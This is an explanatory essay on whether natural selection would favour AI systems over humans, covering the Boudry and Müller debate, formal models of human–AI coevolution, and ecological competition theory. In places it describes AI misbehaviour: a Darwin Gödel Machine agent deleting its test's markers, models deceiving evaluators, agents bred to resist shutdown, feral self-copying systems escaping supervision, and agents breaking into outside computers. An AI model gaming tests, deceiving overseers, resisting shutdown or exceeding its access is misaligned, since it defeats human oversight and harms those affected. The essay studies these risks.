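Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that having many breeders is different from having none. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and often without conscious intent. Breeders with different tastes should also make it less likely that every lineage converges on one selfish type, just as dog breeds diverged.

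He is right about convergence, but variety doesn't help much if a single escaped lineage is enough to cause trouble. If 100 developers each had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a system that copies itself without supervision, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why diversity that is reassuring about the typical system can also be a reason to worry about the worst one.

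The PNAS paper points out that selection continues after the original developer has finished. Platforms may favour systems that hold users' attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour those that are good at attacks. Boudry compares such systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. People cause the harm for their own purposes, and he thinks calling the product selfish adds nothing, just as it would add nothing to say that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. Human responsibility matters for policy, because governments can punish people who breed dangerous systems. It matters less for control, because an agent that a criminal has bred to resist shutdown will also resist when the criminal tries to stop it.

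The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the experimental system whose agents rewrite their own code. It picks an agent from an archive and uses a language model to write a modified version. It then tests the new agent on SWE-bench, which involves fixing bugs in real software, and Polyglot, a set of coding exercises. Agents that do well become the parents of later versions. Because the tests measure programming, agents that get better at them should also get better at improving themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the tests and that none of the agents reproduces on its own. He contrasts the system with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time with no human choosing among them. Tierra produced parasitic programs,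 and later other programs that were parasites on them.

Judged by who controls the copying, the Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of breeding, as Boudry says. But human control may guarantee little. People also set the test that one descendant faced, and it deleted the markers the test relied on. Tierra is good evidence that blind selection among programs can produce selfish ones, which both sides accept.

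AI systems might also both design their successors and decide which ones to keep, a case that neither scenario quite covers. Such selection would have the foresight that Boudry and Friederich emphasise, but foresight protects people only if whoever does the selecting takes their interests into account. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own descendants, replacing the random mutations of biology with directed design. In this model, the traits that evolve depend on how well earlier AI systems design and spread their descendants. If people only approve whatever the previous generation of AI systems recommends, calling them the breeders would be misleading.

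### Whether AI deception serves an interest

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. An agent could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies that vary and pass on their traits. The breeder scenario could then turn into the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry denies that current AI systems deceive anyone in the biologist's sense. A moth with deceptive markings has no idea what it is doing, but its deception serves an interest, because markings that fool predators help the genes for them spread. He sees no equivalent in a language model, since its future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody. In his view, a model that lies in a test is continuing the kind of story it has been given, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

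Boudry is right that a lie is not evidence of a lasting drive. But he also argues that deception currently reduces an AI system's fitness, because companies retrain models that they find deceiving people. If so, developers change the models whose lies they detect and keep using the ones whose lies they miss, so a model's future does depend on whether it fools people. This is the kind of feedback loop he says is missing. It would eliminate deception if detection were perfect, but otherwise it eliminates the clumsy kind first. Boudry cites evidence that models have improved on alignment tests over time, which is what domestication should produce, but a model whose deception the tests can't detect would also score well.

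### When nobody controls the copying

Boudry and Friederich concede that if superintelligent AI systems escaped human supervision and went feral, reproducing by themselves and competing as wild animals do, selection would favour those best at staying alive and eliminating rivals. Such systems would resist reprogramming and shutdown, which both writers consider a grave danger. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

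Removing self-copying programs could make the problem worse. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one self-copying program in 10,000 can hide from a clean-up that destroys 99 per cent of the others, and the survivors then copy themselves until the population returns to its old size. Each clean-up multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary programs by 100, so resistant programs make up about 1 per cent of the population after the first clean-up, half after the second and 99 per cent after the third.

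Boudry accepts this reasoning but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. People have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges one exception, the large Ice Age animals that humans hunted to extinction, but answers that feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones working for people.

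The exception deserves more weight than Boudry gives it. A parasite that kills every host dies with them, and a predator without prey starves, but human hunters who wiped out one animal could eat something else. An AI system that needed electricity and computers but not people would be in the hunters' position, so dependence on its victims would not restrain it. Computer viruses are also a weak precedent, because most don't mutate and so can't evolve to get past a new defence. Boudry's domesticated defenders might still win, but his examples from nature don't show that they would.

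The exchange in PNAS was also about how cautious to be in the meantime. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm of going without a technology, and he blames the principle for deaths from air pollution where fear of nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues go further and want central and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which would be hard to combine with publishing a model's weights.

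### Telling the two scenarios apart

Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeding and ecosystem useful but say regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds.

| What to observe | Breeder scenario | Ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|
| New copies | A person or company ordered nearly all of them | Many are running that nobody ordered |
| What happens when the owner stops paying | The lineage shrinks | Copies keep running on other computers |
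| A trait that people try to remove | Usually becomes rarer | Can spread if it helps copies survive |
| Systems that survive a clean-up | About as easy to remove as before | Harder to remove each time |

The third row is the least reliable test, because an unwanted trait can also spread under breeders who don't notice it. The first two test directly whether people control the copying, and the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would make the first much easier to check. Boudry says that evidence for a Darwinian explanation of deception would have to show that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, pass the tendency on, and succeed because of it.

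In 2026 AI agents repeatedly did things that nobody had authorised, including breaking into the computers of outside organisations. This shows what one generation of systems can do and sometimes will do. It would be evidence of selection only if the agents that behaved this way left more copies than those that didn't, and the copies inherited the tendency. If developers retrain or withdraw the offending models, they will probably leave fewer copies. The break-ins are more relevant to the first row of the table, because an agent that can get into other people's computers may also be able to start copies of itself there.

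## A model of humans and AI systems evolving together

The economist Tyler Cowen read Hendrycks's paper in April 2023 and could not see why Hendrycks found it so convincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complained that Hendrycks had relied on verbal arguments, although economists and evolutionary biologists have plenty of mathematical models for such questions. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so that AI would evolve to please people, at least for a while. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, in which an employer ties a worker's pay to results. He thought people might stop investing in AI systems if the systems shirked completely despite such contracts.

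In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) offer a model in which human preferences affect which AI systems multiply, though the model does not include contracts. They begin with Butler's remark that machines would be kind because they needed people, and ask when natural selection would make this true. Replacement in their model means that humans die out, so a small and powerless human population would count as survival.

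### Helpfulness as insurance

The AI population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running a model. Instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. In each AI generation, a training and deployment cycle of three months to a year, an instance either does something useful for people or puts all its resources into making more copies. Lo and Zhao call these actions "aligned" and "self-directed", terms that describe only what the instance does, whatever its aims. Helping uses up resources, so in normal times a helpful instance leaves fewer copies.

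Occasionally a failure hits the whole AI lineage at once, because its instances share weights, hardware or a power supply. They can continue only if they are repaired. People do some of the repairs and favour instances that have helped them. The lineage may also be able to repair itself.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a shared failure in each AI generation | 0.1 |
| c | Fraction of its normal growth that an instance gives up by helping | 0.3 |
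| s | Chance that people repair a helpful instance (for a self-directed one it is 1 − s) | 0.9 |
| r = 2s − 1 | Difference between those two chances | 0.8 |
| h_A/h_H | The lineage's capacity to repair itself, relative to people's capacity to repair it | 0.1 |

Let f be the share of a lineage's instances that help, and m the number of copies that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation. After a failure, human repair gives an instance h_H copies, and the lineage's own repair adds h_A for every instance. The lineage's expected growth rate, in logarithms, is then

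p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − f c)].

More help raises the first term and lowers the second. Logarithms are appropriate because growth compounds, so one terrible generation can undo many good ones. Growth is fastest where a little more help would gain as much after failures as it loses in normal times:

p r/(1 − s + h_A/h_H + f r) = (1 − p)c/(1 − f c).

Solving for f gives the share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours:

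selected share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r.

The share is 0 if this value is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The term p/c is the value of help as insurance, which rises when failures are common and help takes little to provide. The next term subtracts for repairs that people mistakenly give to self-directed instances, and the last term subtracts for repairs that the lineage can do itself.

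With the example values, the selected share is 0.333 − 0.1125 − 0.1125, or about 0.11. A lineage with this share leaves about 3 per cent fewer copies than a wholly self-directed one in a normal generation, but 43 per cent more after a failure. Over ten generations with one failure, it gains about 6 per cent relative to the self-directed lineage, even if no instance understands this or cares about people.

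The advantage is easily lost. If s drops below about 0.845, the selected share falls to zero, so people who make the right repair decision 84 times in 100 get no help. The share also falls to zero if h_A/h_H rises above about 0.196, which means the lineage can do only about a fifth as much repair as people can. Once the ratio reaches 0.37, the share stays at zero even if people always make the right repair decision.

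This is still a counterexample to the selection argument's second premise, that selection favours systems that spend resources on their own spread. Here the fastest-growing lineage spends some of its resources on people.

### Why shared benefits don't count

If a helpful lineage cures a disease, the healthier population might build twice as many data centres, open to every lineage. In normal times, a self-directed instance would then leave 2m copies instead of m, and a helpful one 1.4m instead of 0.7m. The helpful instance would still leave 70 per cent as many copies as the self-directed one. Selection depends on relative growth, so a benefit that all lineages share can't favour the one that produced it. Even if Butler's machines depended completely on human prosperity, each lineage would still do best by leaving the others to maintain that prosperity.

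The selected share depends on people directing their support at the systems that help. If s is one half, people repair helpful and self-directed instances equally often, and the selected share is zero no matter how much the machines depend on people.

People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, which is closer to what Cowen had in mind. Let B be the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal growth. If rB is at least c, the rewards make up for the growth lost by helping, and selection favours full helpfulness even if failures are rare. In the example, B would have to be at least 0.375, which is a large bonus because the instance's normal growth already reflects the money it earns from customers.

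Hendrycks points out, however, that trainers reward a system for saying what they believe to be true, so a system that knows more than its trainers may learn to tell them what they expect to hear. In Lo and Zhao's terms, s would then fall as AI systems became more capable.

### How the insurance can lapse

Selection can also remove the conditions that made helping worthwhile. A lineage might repair itself instead of helping people in exchange for repairs. Each unit of growth given up to help people yields r/c units of human repair, or about 2.7 in the example. If giving up the same unit for self-repair yields more than that, Lo and Zhao find that selection switches entirely to self-repair, and helpfulness vanishes abruptly instead of tapering off.

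Growth in the AI population can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair, doubling the number of instances halves the repair each one gets. In the example, this raises h_A/h_H from 0.1 to 0.2, just past the limit of 0.196, which is enough to end helpfulness.

People may also stop choosing between AI systems, because judging them takes effort and everyone enjoys the resulting help whether or not they made that effort. Lo and Zhao therefore include two kinds of people, those who judge carefully and those who repair at random. If both benefit equally, the careless ones save the effort and gradually replace the careful ones. If careful people get some extra benefit, they can survive, but only if there are enough of them to begin with. With the example's numbers, selection favours any helpfulness only if more than about 86 per cent of people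 are careful.

Direct human control over copying can also help, but Lo and Zhao find that it may reward AI systems for looking helpful or evading the controls, and that its benefits can fade after the control ends.

### How much help people need

An AI population that is slightly helpful may still be fatal. Lo and Zhao set the growth rate of the human population at

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋].

Here γ is the rate at which humanity would grow without AI, β₊ is the benefit of helpful activity and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity. Λ measures people's exposure to AI and rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. To find the help people need in the long run, set this growth rate to zero at the highest exposure, Λ_max, and solve for f:

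required share = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max)/(β₊ + β₋).

If exposure can rise without limit, γ/Λ_max counts as zero and humanity's own growth offers no protection. A selected share of 0.11 would then be enough only if helpful activity did more than eight times as much good as self-directed activity did harm. Otherwise, the human population shrinks towards zero if AI can outgrow people without their repairs. Good judgement can therefore preserve some helpfulness in AI and still not be accurate enough to prevent human extinction.

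The outcome may also depend on luck. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could do more repair, which increased the helpfulness that selection favoured and so helped the population grow further. The AI population also grew, as did people's exposure to it. From identical starting conditions, people did well in a run with five shared failures in the first human generation and died out in a run with only one. The five failures had held AI back while the human population grew. Helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

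### Full dependence on people

In the model, AI lineages that cannot repair themselves at all cannot drive the human population to zero, even when they help people too little. As the human population shrinks, people can do less repair, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. AI becomes scarce relative to people, people's exposure to it falls, and humanity's own growth eventually outweighs the harm. In a simulation with a selected share of 0.20 and a required share of 0.32, the human population declined until the AI population collapsed. Both populations then recovered.

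This protection exists because AI is weak without people, not because it is kind. Without self-repair, the selected share stays the same however few people are left. The guarantee is also limited, because Lo and Zhao treat population as a quantity that can shrink to any fraction and grow back. Their proof rules out a permanent slide to zero but allows a crash to a handful of people, and a real population that small could easily die out.

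### Testing the assumptions

Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people, which is much of what someone making the selection argument has to prove. They don't derive the harm from competition for land or energy, so the model cannot show whether AI would displace people through competitive exclusion. If exposure has a ceiling and humanity's own growth exceeds the greatest possible harm, the required share is below zero, and people survive alongside a completely self-directed AI population. Population growth is also a poor measure of human welfare, since people in many rich countries have few children.

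The account of repair is hard to reconcile with how people fix software. Helpfulness is an advantage only if people can repair helpful instances without also repairing self-directed ones from the same lineage. But in their analysis of full dependence, Lo and Zhao treat repair as something like a software patch, which works for every instance that uses it. Both can be true if people can withhold the patch from instances they distrust, as a software company can refuse updates to unlicensed users. If they can't, s is effectively one half and helpfulness gives no advantage.

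Another assumption is that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently, so that about 11 per cent of them can help while the rest copy themselves. Yet the shared weights that make instances fail together may also make them act together. Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case in which a whole lineage takes the same action in each generation. The lineage then can't mix the two actions as insurance, and selection generally favours either full helpfulness or none. With the example's numbers, it favours none. Real agents probably fall somewhere between acting independently and all acting alike. Lo and Zhao cite an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an intrusion into the company Hugging Face.

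Selection may also be too slow to matter. Lo and Zhao usually assume that the AI population is already at the selected share. In the example, a lineage at that share grows only about 0.6 per cent faster per generation than a self-directed one. If it starts at one ten-thousandth the size of the self-directed one, it needs about 1,470 generations on average to catch up. That is several centuries even if each generation lasts only three months, and developers would have redesigned the AI systems many times by then.

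Nobody has measured the main quantities, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values, with the failure rate p between 0.1 and 5 per cent and no self-repair. Selection favoured some helpfulness in 7.9 per cent of the draws, and enough to meet the required share under unlimited exposure in 2.4 per cent. Shifting four of the ranges in a favourable direction raised the 2.4 per cent figure to 99.7 per cent, and a reward of B = 0.2 alone raised it to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages are not odds of survival, and the large differences between them support that warning. The example's failure rate is 10 per cent, twice the top of their original range, and at 5 per cent its selected share would be zero.

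The model also leaves out firms and states, though most people will never decide individually whether to repair an AI system. A government could tax everyone to pay for inspectors, which would stop careless people from benefiting at the expense of careful ones. A company may restore whichever systems make money, even if they harm people who aren't its customers. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) does include governance in a model of the two populations, and in its simulations either too little or too much governance can spoil coexistence.

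### Other formal models

In Harris's model of self-designing AI, people keep control of the copying by deciding how much computing power each AI system's descendants receive, which is the system's fitness. This is a breeder scenario in which the breeders cannot choose the mutations. Fitness still need not rise, because each system might forever design a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the systems can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself. Those copies preserve a good design when the system's other descendants turn out worse.

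High fitness is good for people only if they allocate computing power well. A system that gets 5 units of fitness from its real ability and 3 from misleading its evaluators does as well as an honest system with 8. Harris shows that when deception adds to fitness, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. A single catastrophic system could also outweigh the benefits of all the others, even while average fitness approached its maximum. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would stop systems from gaining by winning over human judges, but they could still cheat the tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's descendant did.

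Harris's model therefore suggests that s may fall as AI systems evolve, whereas Lo and Zhao fix the accuracy of careful people in advance. Harris's model does not include a human population that could shrink or a point at which people lose control of the computers, so it cannot show whether humans survive.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) comes closer to Cowen's interest in contracts by modelling people and AI as two parties bargaining over resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives up resources only for what it needs from them. Suppose that people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share is enough to keep them working. A bargain can then leave both sides better off only if the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without people. Even if the AI depends on people completely, such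 a bargain isn't guaranteed. An AI with enough bargaining power can give people just enough to keep them working, which may leave them worse off than before AI, although Lo and Zhao would count them as survivors.

Mohseni also considers competition among AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned variants leave people a fifth of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned variants spread unless penalties take at least a fifth of their resources on average. Losing customers counts as a penalty, so Cowen's buyers could provide part of it. Monitors who catch half of the misaligned variants and take 60 per cent of the resources of those they catch would impose an average loss of 30 per cent, which is enough. But if the monitors come from the AI population itself, they catch a smaller share of offenders as misaligned variants spread among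 them. With these numbers, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

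## Whether a fitter competitor eliminates the weaker one

The third premise of the selection argument is that AI systems will outcompete humans for resources that both need, taking so much that humans lose control or die out. Its defenders often appeal to nature, where superior species seem to drive out inferior ones. Ecologists have worked out in some detail when this happens, and it depends on more than which species is superior.

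### Competitive exclusion

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He was describing two populations that don't interbreed, live in the same place and occupy exactly the same niche, meaning that they make their living in the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it eventually displaces the other completely.

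Hardin explains this by imagining a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank confiscates $1 million, taking from each in proportion to what they have. Confiscation leaves the ratio between the accounts unchanged, but the difference in interest keeps shifting it, so the second depositor eventually has practically everything. If the two start with equal savings, the second depositor needs about 47,000 years to own 99 per cent of the money.

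*Theoretical community ecology*, a summary of research at the Technion, an Israeli university, recommends asking how long two species will coexist, not just whether one eventually wins. Well-matched competitors can coexist for a long time even if they use the same resources. But if AI systems improved quickly, they and humans wouldn't stay well matched, so this would offer humans little reassurance.

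It can also be hard to tell in advance which competitor is better. Hardin describes more than a decade of experiments in which Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but which one varied, even when the researchers kept conditions as constant as they could. Newcomers don't always win either. In the experiment reported in *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, a native wildflower could spread into established stands of its introduced relative on both wet and dry soil.

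Hardin warns that no experiment can test the principle by itself. Ecologists count it as confirmation if one species eliminates the other, but if both survive, they conclude that the niches must differ in some way they had overlooked. He thinks this is acceptable for one element of a larger theory, as it is for Newton's first law of motion. But nobody can use the principle to show that machines will displace humans without first showing, on other grounds, that they share a niche.

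Competitors may also affect each other in ways besides using up resources. In *Interspecific information use facilitates species coexistence in ecosystems*, Tao, Kang and colleagues (2025) model predators that use information from other predator species. More species can then coexist than the exclusion principle allows, and the model reproduces the results of two classic experiments that contradict the principle.

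### How much better a competitor has to be

Humans and AI systems clearly don't have identical niches, so the question is what happens when niches overlap only partly. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, answers it for a model of animals that feed on the same set of resources. The outcome depends on two quantities:

- **Competitive ability, κ (kappa).** This is the amount a species could harvest if its resources were at their fullest, minus the amount it needs to keep its numbers steady, divided by the sensitivity of its growth to changes in supply.
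- **Niche overlap, ρ (rho).** This measures how far two species use the same resources, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

Species 1 excludes species 2 if ρκ₁/κ₂ is greater than 1, because growth in species 1 then holds back species 2 more than it holds back species 1 itself. The two coexist only if neither can do this to the other, which requires

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

A competitor three times as able as its rival therefore eliminates it at an overlap (ρ) of 0.8, where the limit is 1.25, but not at 0.2, where the limit is 5. Under Chesson's equations, if the stronger species is *a* times as able, the weaker one settles at (1 − ρa)/(1 − ρ²) of the population it would have alone, or at zero if this is negative.

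| Overlap (ρ) | Limit on the stronger side's advantage (1/ρ) | Weaker population when the stronger side is three times as able |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | None |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 11% of its size alone |
| 0.2 | 5 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% |

So being fitter does not by itself mean that a population will eliminate its competitor, but the weaker population can still shrink substantially when the two coexist. At an overlap of 0.2, the weaker population loses 58 per cent of its numbers, while the stronger one keeps 97 per cent of what it would have alone.

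If the overlap is fixed at any value above zero, an advantage that grows without limit will eventually exceed 1/ρ. Reducing the overlap may not delay this much. With an overlap of 0.2, the limit is 5, and a ratio of abilities that started at 1 and doubled every year would pass it after 2.3 years. Cutting the overlap to 0.01 would raise the limit to 100, but the ratio would pass that only 4.3 years later.

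However, κ doesn't measure intelligence, and in Chesson's model harvesting faster raises it only up to a limit. Suppose a species could harvest 2 units, needs 1 unit to maintain itself and has a sensitivity of 1, so that κ is (2 − 1)/1 = 1. If it consumes everything twice as fast, its potential harvest and its sensitivity both double, and κ becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. At a hundred times the original speed κ is 1.99, and it never reaches 2, because a species that consumes faster also depletes its own supplies faster. This limit doesn't protect the weaker competitor where overlap is high and a small advantage is enough to eliminate it. It also doesn't protect a population that can barely feed itself, because its κ is close to zero and even a modest competitor's is many times higher.

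These calculations shouldn't be read as forecasts. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) complain in *Chesson's coexistence theory* that ecologists often oversimplify Chesson's ideas and use them to justify false claims. The theory's treatment of changing environments assumes that fluctuations are small and that their statistical properties stay constant. A competitor that keeps redesigning itself would break that assumption.

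### What humans and AI systems would compete for

People need food, water and somewhere to live. AI systems need electricity, chips, cooling and buildings to house the computers. These immediate needs overlap very little, but meeting many of them takes the same resources. Wheat and solar panels compete for land and sunlight, and a city and a data centre may draw water from the same river. People and AI systems also both use metals and construction materials.

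The overlap would therefore depend on how much AI systems expanded and where. A few thousand data centres could coexist with farming indefinitely. If AI systems covered most of the world's farmland with solar panels, the overlap would be severe, even though machines don't eat food. They might instead build in deserts or in space, where the overlap would be small. An animal's overlap with its rivals changes slowly because its body limits what it can eat, but AI systems could switch to new resources within a few years, which could increase or reduce their overlap with humans. Today's small overlap is weak evidence of safety unless there is some reason why AI systems would leave farmland alone.

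Chesson's criterion also leaves out several things that would matter between humans and machines, including dependence, property and law. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that can't repair themselves depend on humans, which stops them from driving the human population to zero. Property and law let a farmer who refuses to sell a field keep it even if an AI company could use it far more productively, a protection no animal has against a better competitor.

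Laws could also protect humans in the way a predator can protect a weaker species. Chesson explains that when a predator kills members of the dominant species, that species has to harvest more just to maintain its numbers, which lowers its κ and may bring the ratio back within the limits. Taxes on computing power, or inspections that shut down dangerous systems, might do the same to AI. But a predator doesn't need its prey's consent, whereas courts and inspectors can restrain AI systems only as long as people can enforce their decisions. Property and law therefore support human survival while humans have control, but they don't prove that humans will keep it.

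Deliberate attack is the most serious omission. Chesson notes that species can also interfere with each other directly or eat each other, apart from competing for resources. Low overlap in resource use would not protect people from AI systems that tried to kill them, or from other people using AI systems as weapons. Such attacks could cause human extinction, but through hostility and military power, which the selection argument would have to establish separately.

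### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec's main example of the effect of a superior competitor is what happened to South America's mammals after the Panama land bridge joined the continent to North America. South America had long been isolated, and its predators included the sparassodonts, an extinct group of marsupial-like meat-eaters with fox-like and sabre-toothed members. Frozen Evolution's *Species selection can also explain evolutionary and ecological processes* summarises the traditional account, in which the northern species won because they had evolved on a larger territory against more rivals.

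The overall result was lopsided. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, a paper on the history of South American rodents, more than half of South America's present mammal genera (groups of closely related species) descend from northern immigrants, while only about 10 per cent of North America's have southern ancestors. But the exchange went both ways. Ground sloths had reached North America by about 9 million years ago, before the land bridge formed, and *Frozen Evolution* also lists an opossum and an armadillo among the southern animals that settled there.

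The timing fits the traditional account badly. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* puts the closure of the isthmus at about 3 million years ago, and the main waves of migration began about 2.7 million years ago. A relative of the raccoon had reached South America by about 7.3 million years ago. Sparassodonts were already dying out at a high rate 16 or 17 million years ago, long before any of these animals arrived. An article in The Conversation reports that sparassodonts and the native hoofed mammals had mostly disappeared by the main exchange, and that the supposed competitors probably never met. If so, northern carnivores moved into niches that were already empty.

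The last sparassodonts included *Thylacosmilus atrox*, a sabre-toothed predator weighing about 117 kilograms. *Smilodon*, the sabre-toothed cat, came from the north and seems to have hunted in the same way, so it could have excluded *Thylacosmilus* if the two had met. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) tested whether they could have met by comparing temperature and rainfall where their fossils lay. On a scale from 0 to 1, the climate of *Thylacosmilus* overlapped by only 0.10 with that of *Smilodon populator* and by 0.34 with that of a second species, *Smilodon fatalis*. But *Thylacosmilus* lived only in Argentina, where nobody has found *Smilodon fatalis*. The researchers suspect that *Thylacosmilus* died out because it tolerated a narrower range of climates and the climate changed.

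This evidence is thin. The main comparison used only 28 fossils across all three species, with inaccurate dates and coarse climate data, so it could have missed competition that did occur. Sharing a climate also doesn't mean sharing prey, which is closer to what ρ measures. Still, several earlier studies of sparassodonts and northern carnivores also found no clear sign of competition, and the sparassodonts began declining millions of years too early for the northern carnivores to have started the decline.

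Other southern mammals may well have suffered from the newcomers. According to an article on TheScienceBreaker, a site where scientists summarise their research, sparassodonts were already declining, but the northern carnivores were probably more efficient predators, with larger brains and specialised teeth, and many South American mammals could not survive their arrival. The climate was also getting cooler and drier, which makes the causes hard to separate. If the carnivores were to blame, many of their victims were probably prey rather than competitors for food. That would be predation, which is a poor model for machines that displace people merely by using resources better.

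Moravec's example therefore doesn't support a general rule that superior competitors eliminate inferior ones, though it does show that a whole group of dominant predators can disappear and that newcomers can then take its place.

### Horses and human wages

People who expect machines to make workers redundant often compare the workers to horses. For centuries, horses pulled ploughs and carts, and each improvement in wagons and roads gave them more to do. Then engines became cheaper than horses for nearly all of this work, and people bred far fewer horses.

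Horses declined because people decided how many to breed, and an owner had little reason to keep a working horse that cost $6 a day to feed and earned $5. This wasn't competitive exclusion, because horses and engines didn't compete for food. A population can shrink without sharing any resource with its rival if its numbers depend on its usefulness to somebody else.

Human numbers don't depend on usefulness in this way. Unlike horses, people can have children whether or not an employer will need them, and they can live on property or public benefits without selling their work, as many retired people do. The comparison with horses fits best for people who own nothing and have no government willing to support them. It would fit everyone else better if they lost their property or their political power, so a defender of the third premise has to explain how that would happen.

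The theory of comparative advantage gives economists a different reason to expect that people will always find work. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or check 10 insurance claims, while a person can write one report or check one claim. In the time it takes to check a claim, the AI system could write 10 reports, but the person could write only one. If the person checks a claim in exchange for 5 reports, the person gets 5 reports instead of 1, and the AI system's owner gives up 5 instead of 10.

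Both sides gain from trading, but that doesn't guarantee either of them enough to live on. If reports sell for 2 cents each, an hour of the AI system's time is worth $2, and it can check claims for 20 cents each. Customers won't pay a person more than that for the same work, so someone who checks one claim an hour earns at most $1.60 in an eight-hour day. That is ten times what the person would earn by writing reports, but it isn't enough to live on if a day's food costs $3.

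More capable AI could push wages in either direction. If the AI system learned to check 100 claims an hour, the most a person could charge would fall from 20 cents to 2 cents. If computing power were scarce and had much more valuable uses, an hour of the AI system's time would cost more, and people could charge more for the work it left to them. Food could also become more expensive, even while most other things became cheaper, if owners of AI systems outbid farmers for land. Anyone who owned some of that land would gain from the higher price, so how each person fared would depend heavily on what they owned.

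Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something after the engine arrived, but most of them still lost their jobs. The theory of comparative advantage is a good reply to the claim that people will have nothing useful to do, but it doesn't rule out their wages falling below the cost of living.

### Merging with the winner

Competition between two populations can also end with one becoming part of the other. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would treat them as a unit. Evolution has produced such units before, when genes joined to form chromosomes and single cells formed bodies. A Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology press release about the article, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, compares the idea to the ancient fusion of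 two microbes that led to complex cells. The two biologists see early signs in the influence AI already has on people's lives, including, according to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, their choice of partners.

Influence isn't enough, though. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that a combination of humans and AI would count as an evolutionary individual only if the combination itself reproduced and passed on its traits. He describes three routes:

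- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers retrain and update a system that people rely on, which changes the conditions under which humans evolve. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. No new individual forms, because the combination has no offspring.
- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Independent AI lineages form partnerships with humans, as different species do in nature. The partners' interests may diverge, so each needs ways to punish or avoid bad partners.
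- **AI that children inherit.** Every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Families with different combinations could then have different numbers of descendants, and selection would act on person and machine together.

The third route would be slow, because the combination could reproduce only as fast as people do. Ten human generations take about 250 years, during which developers might redesign the AI part hundreds of times. Selection on families probably couldn't keep up unless some institution kept the inherited systems fairly constant.

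Rainey's business example could happen faster. Companies compete but don't normally have offspring. If a company stored its knowledge, routines and training methods in an AI system, somebody could copy that system to a new place and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble its parent. Competition would favour the combinations of staff and AI system that were best at producing more of themselves. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep employees according to how well they comply with the AI system's decisions.

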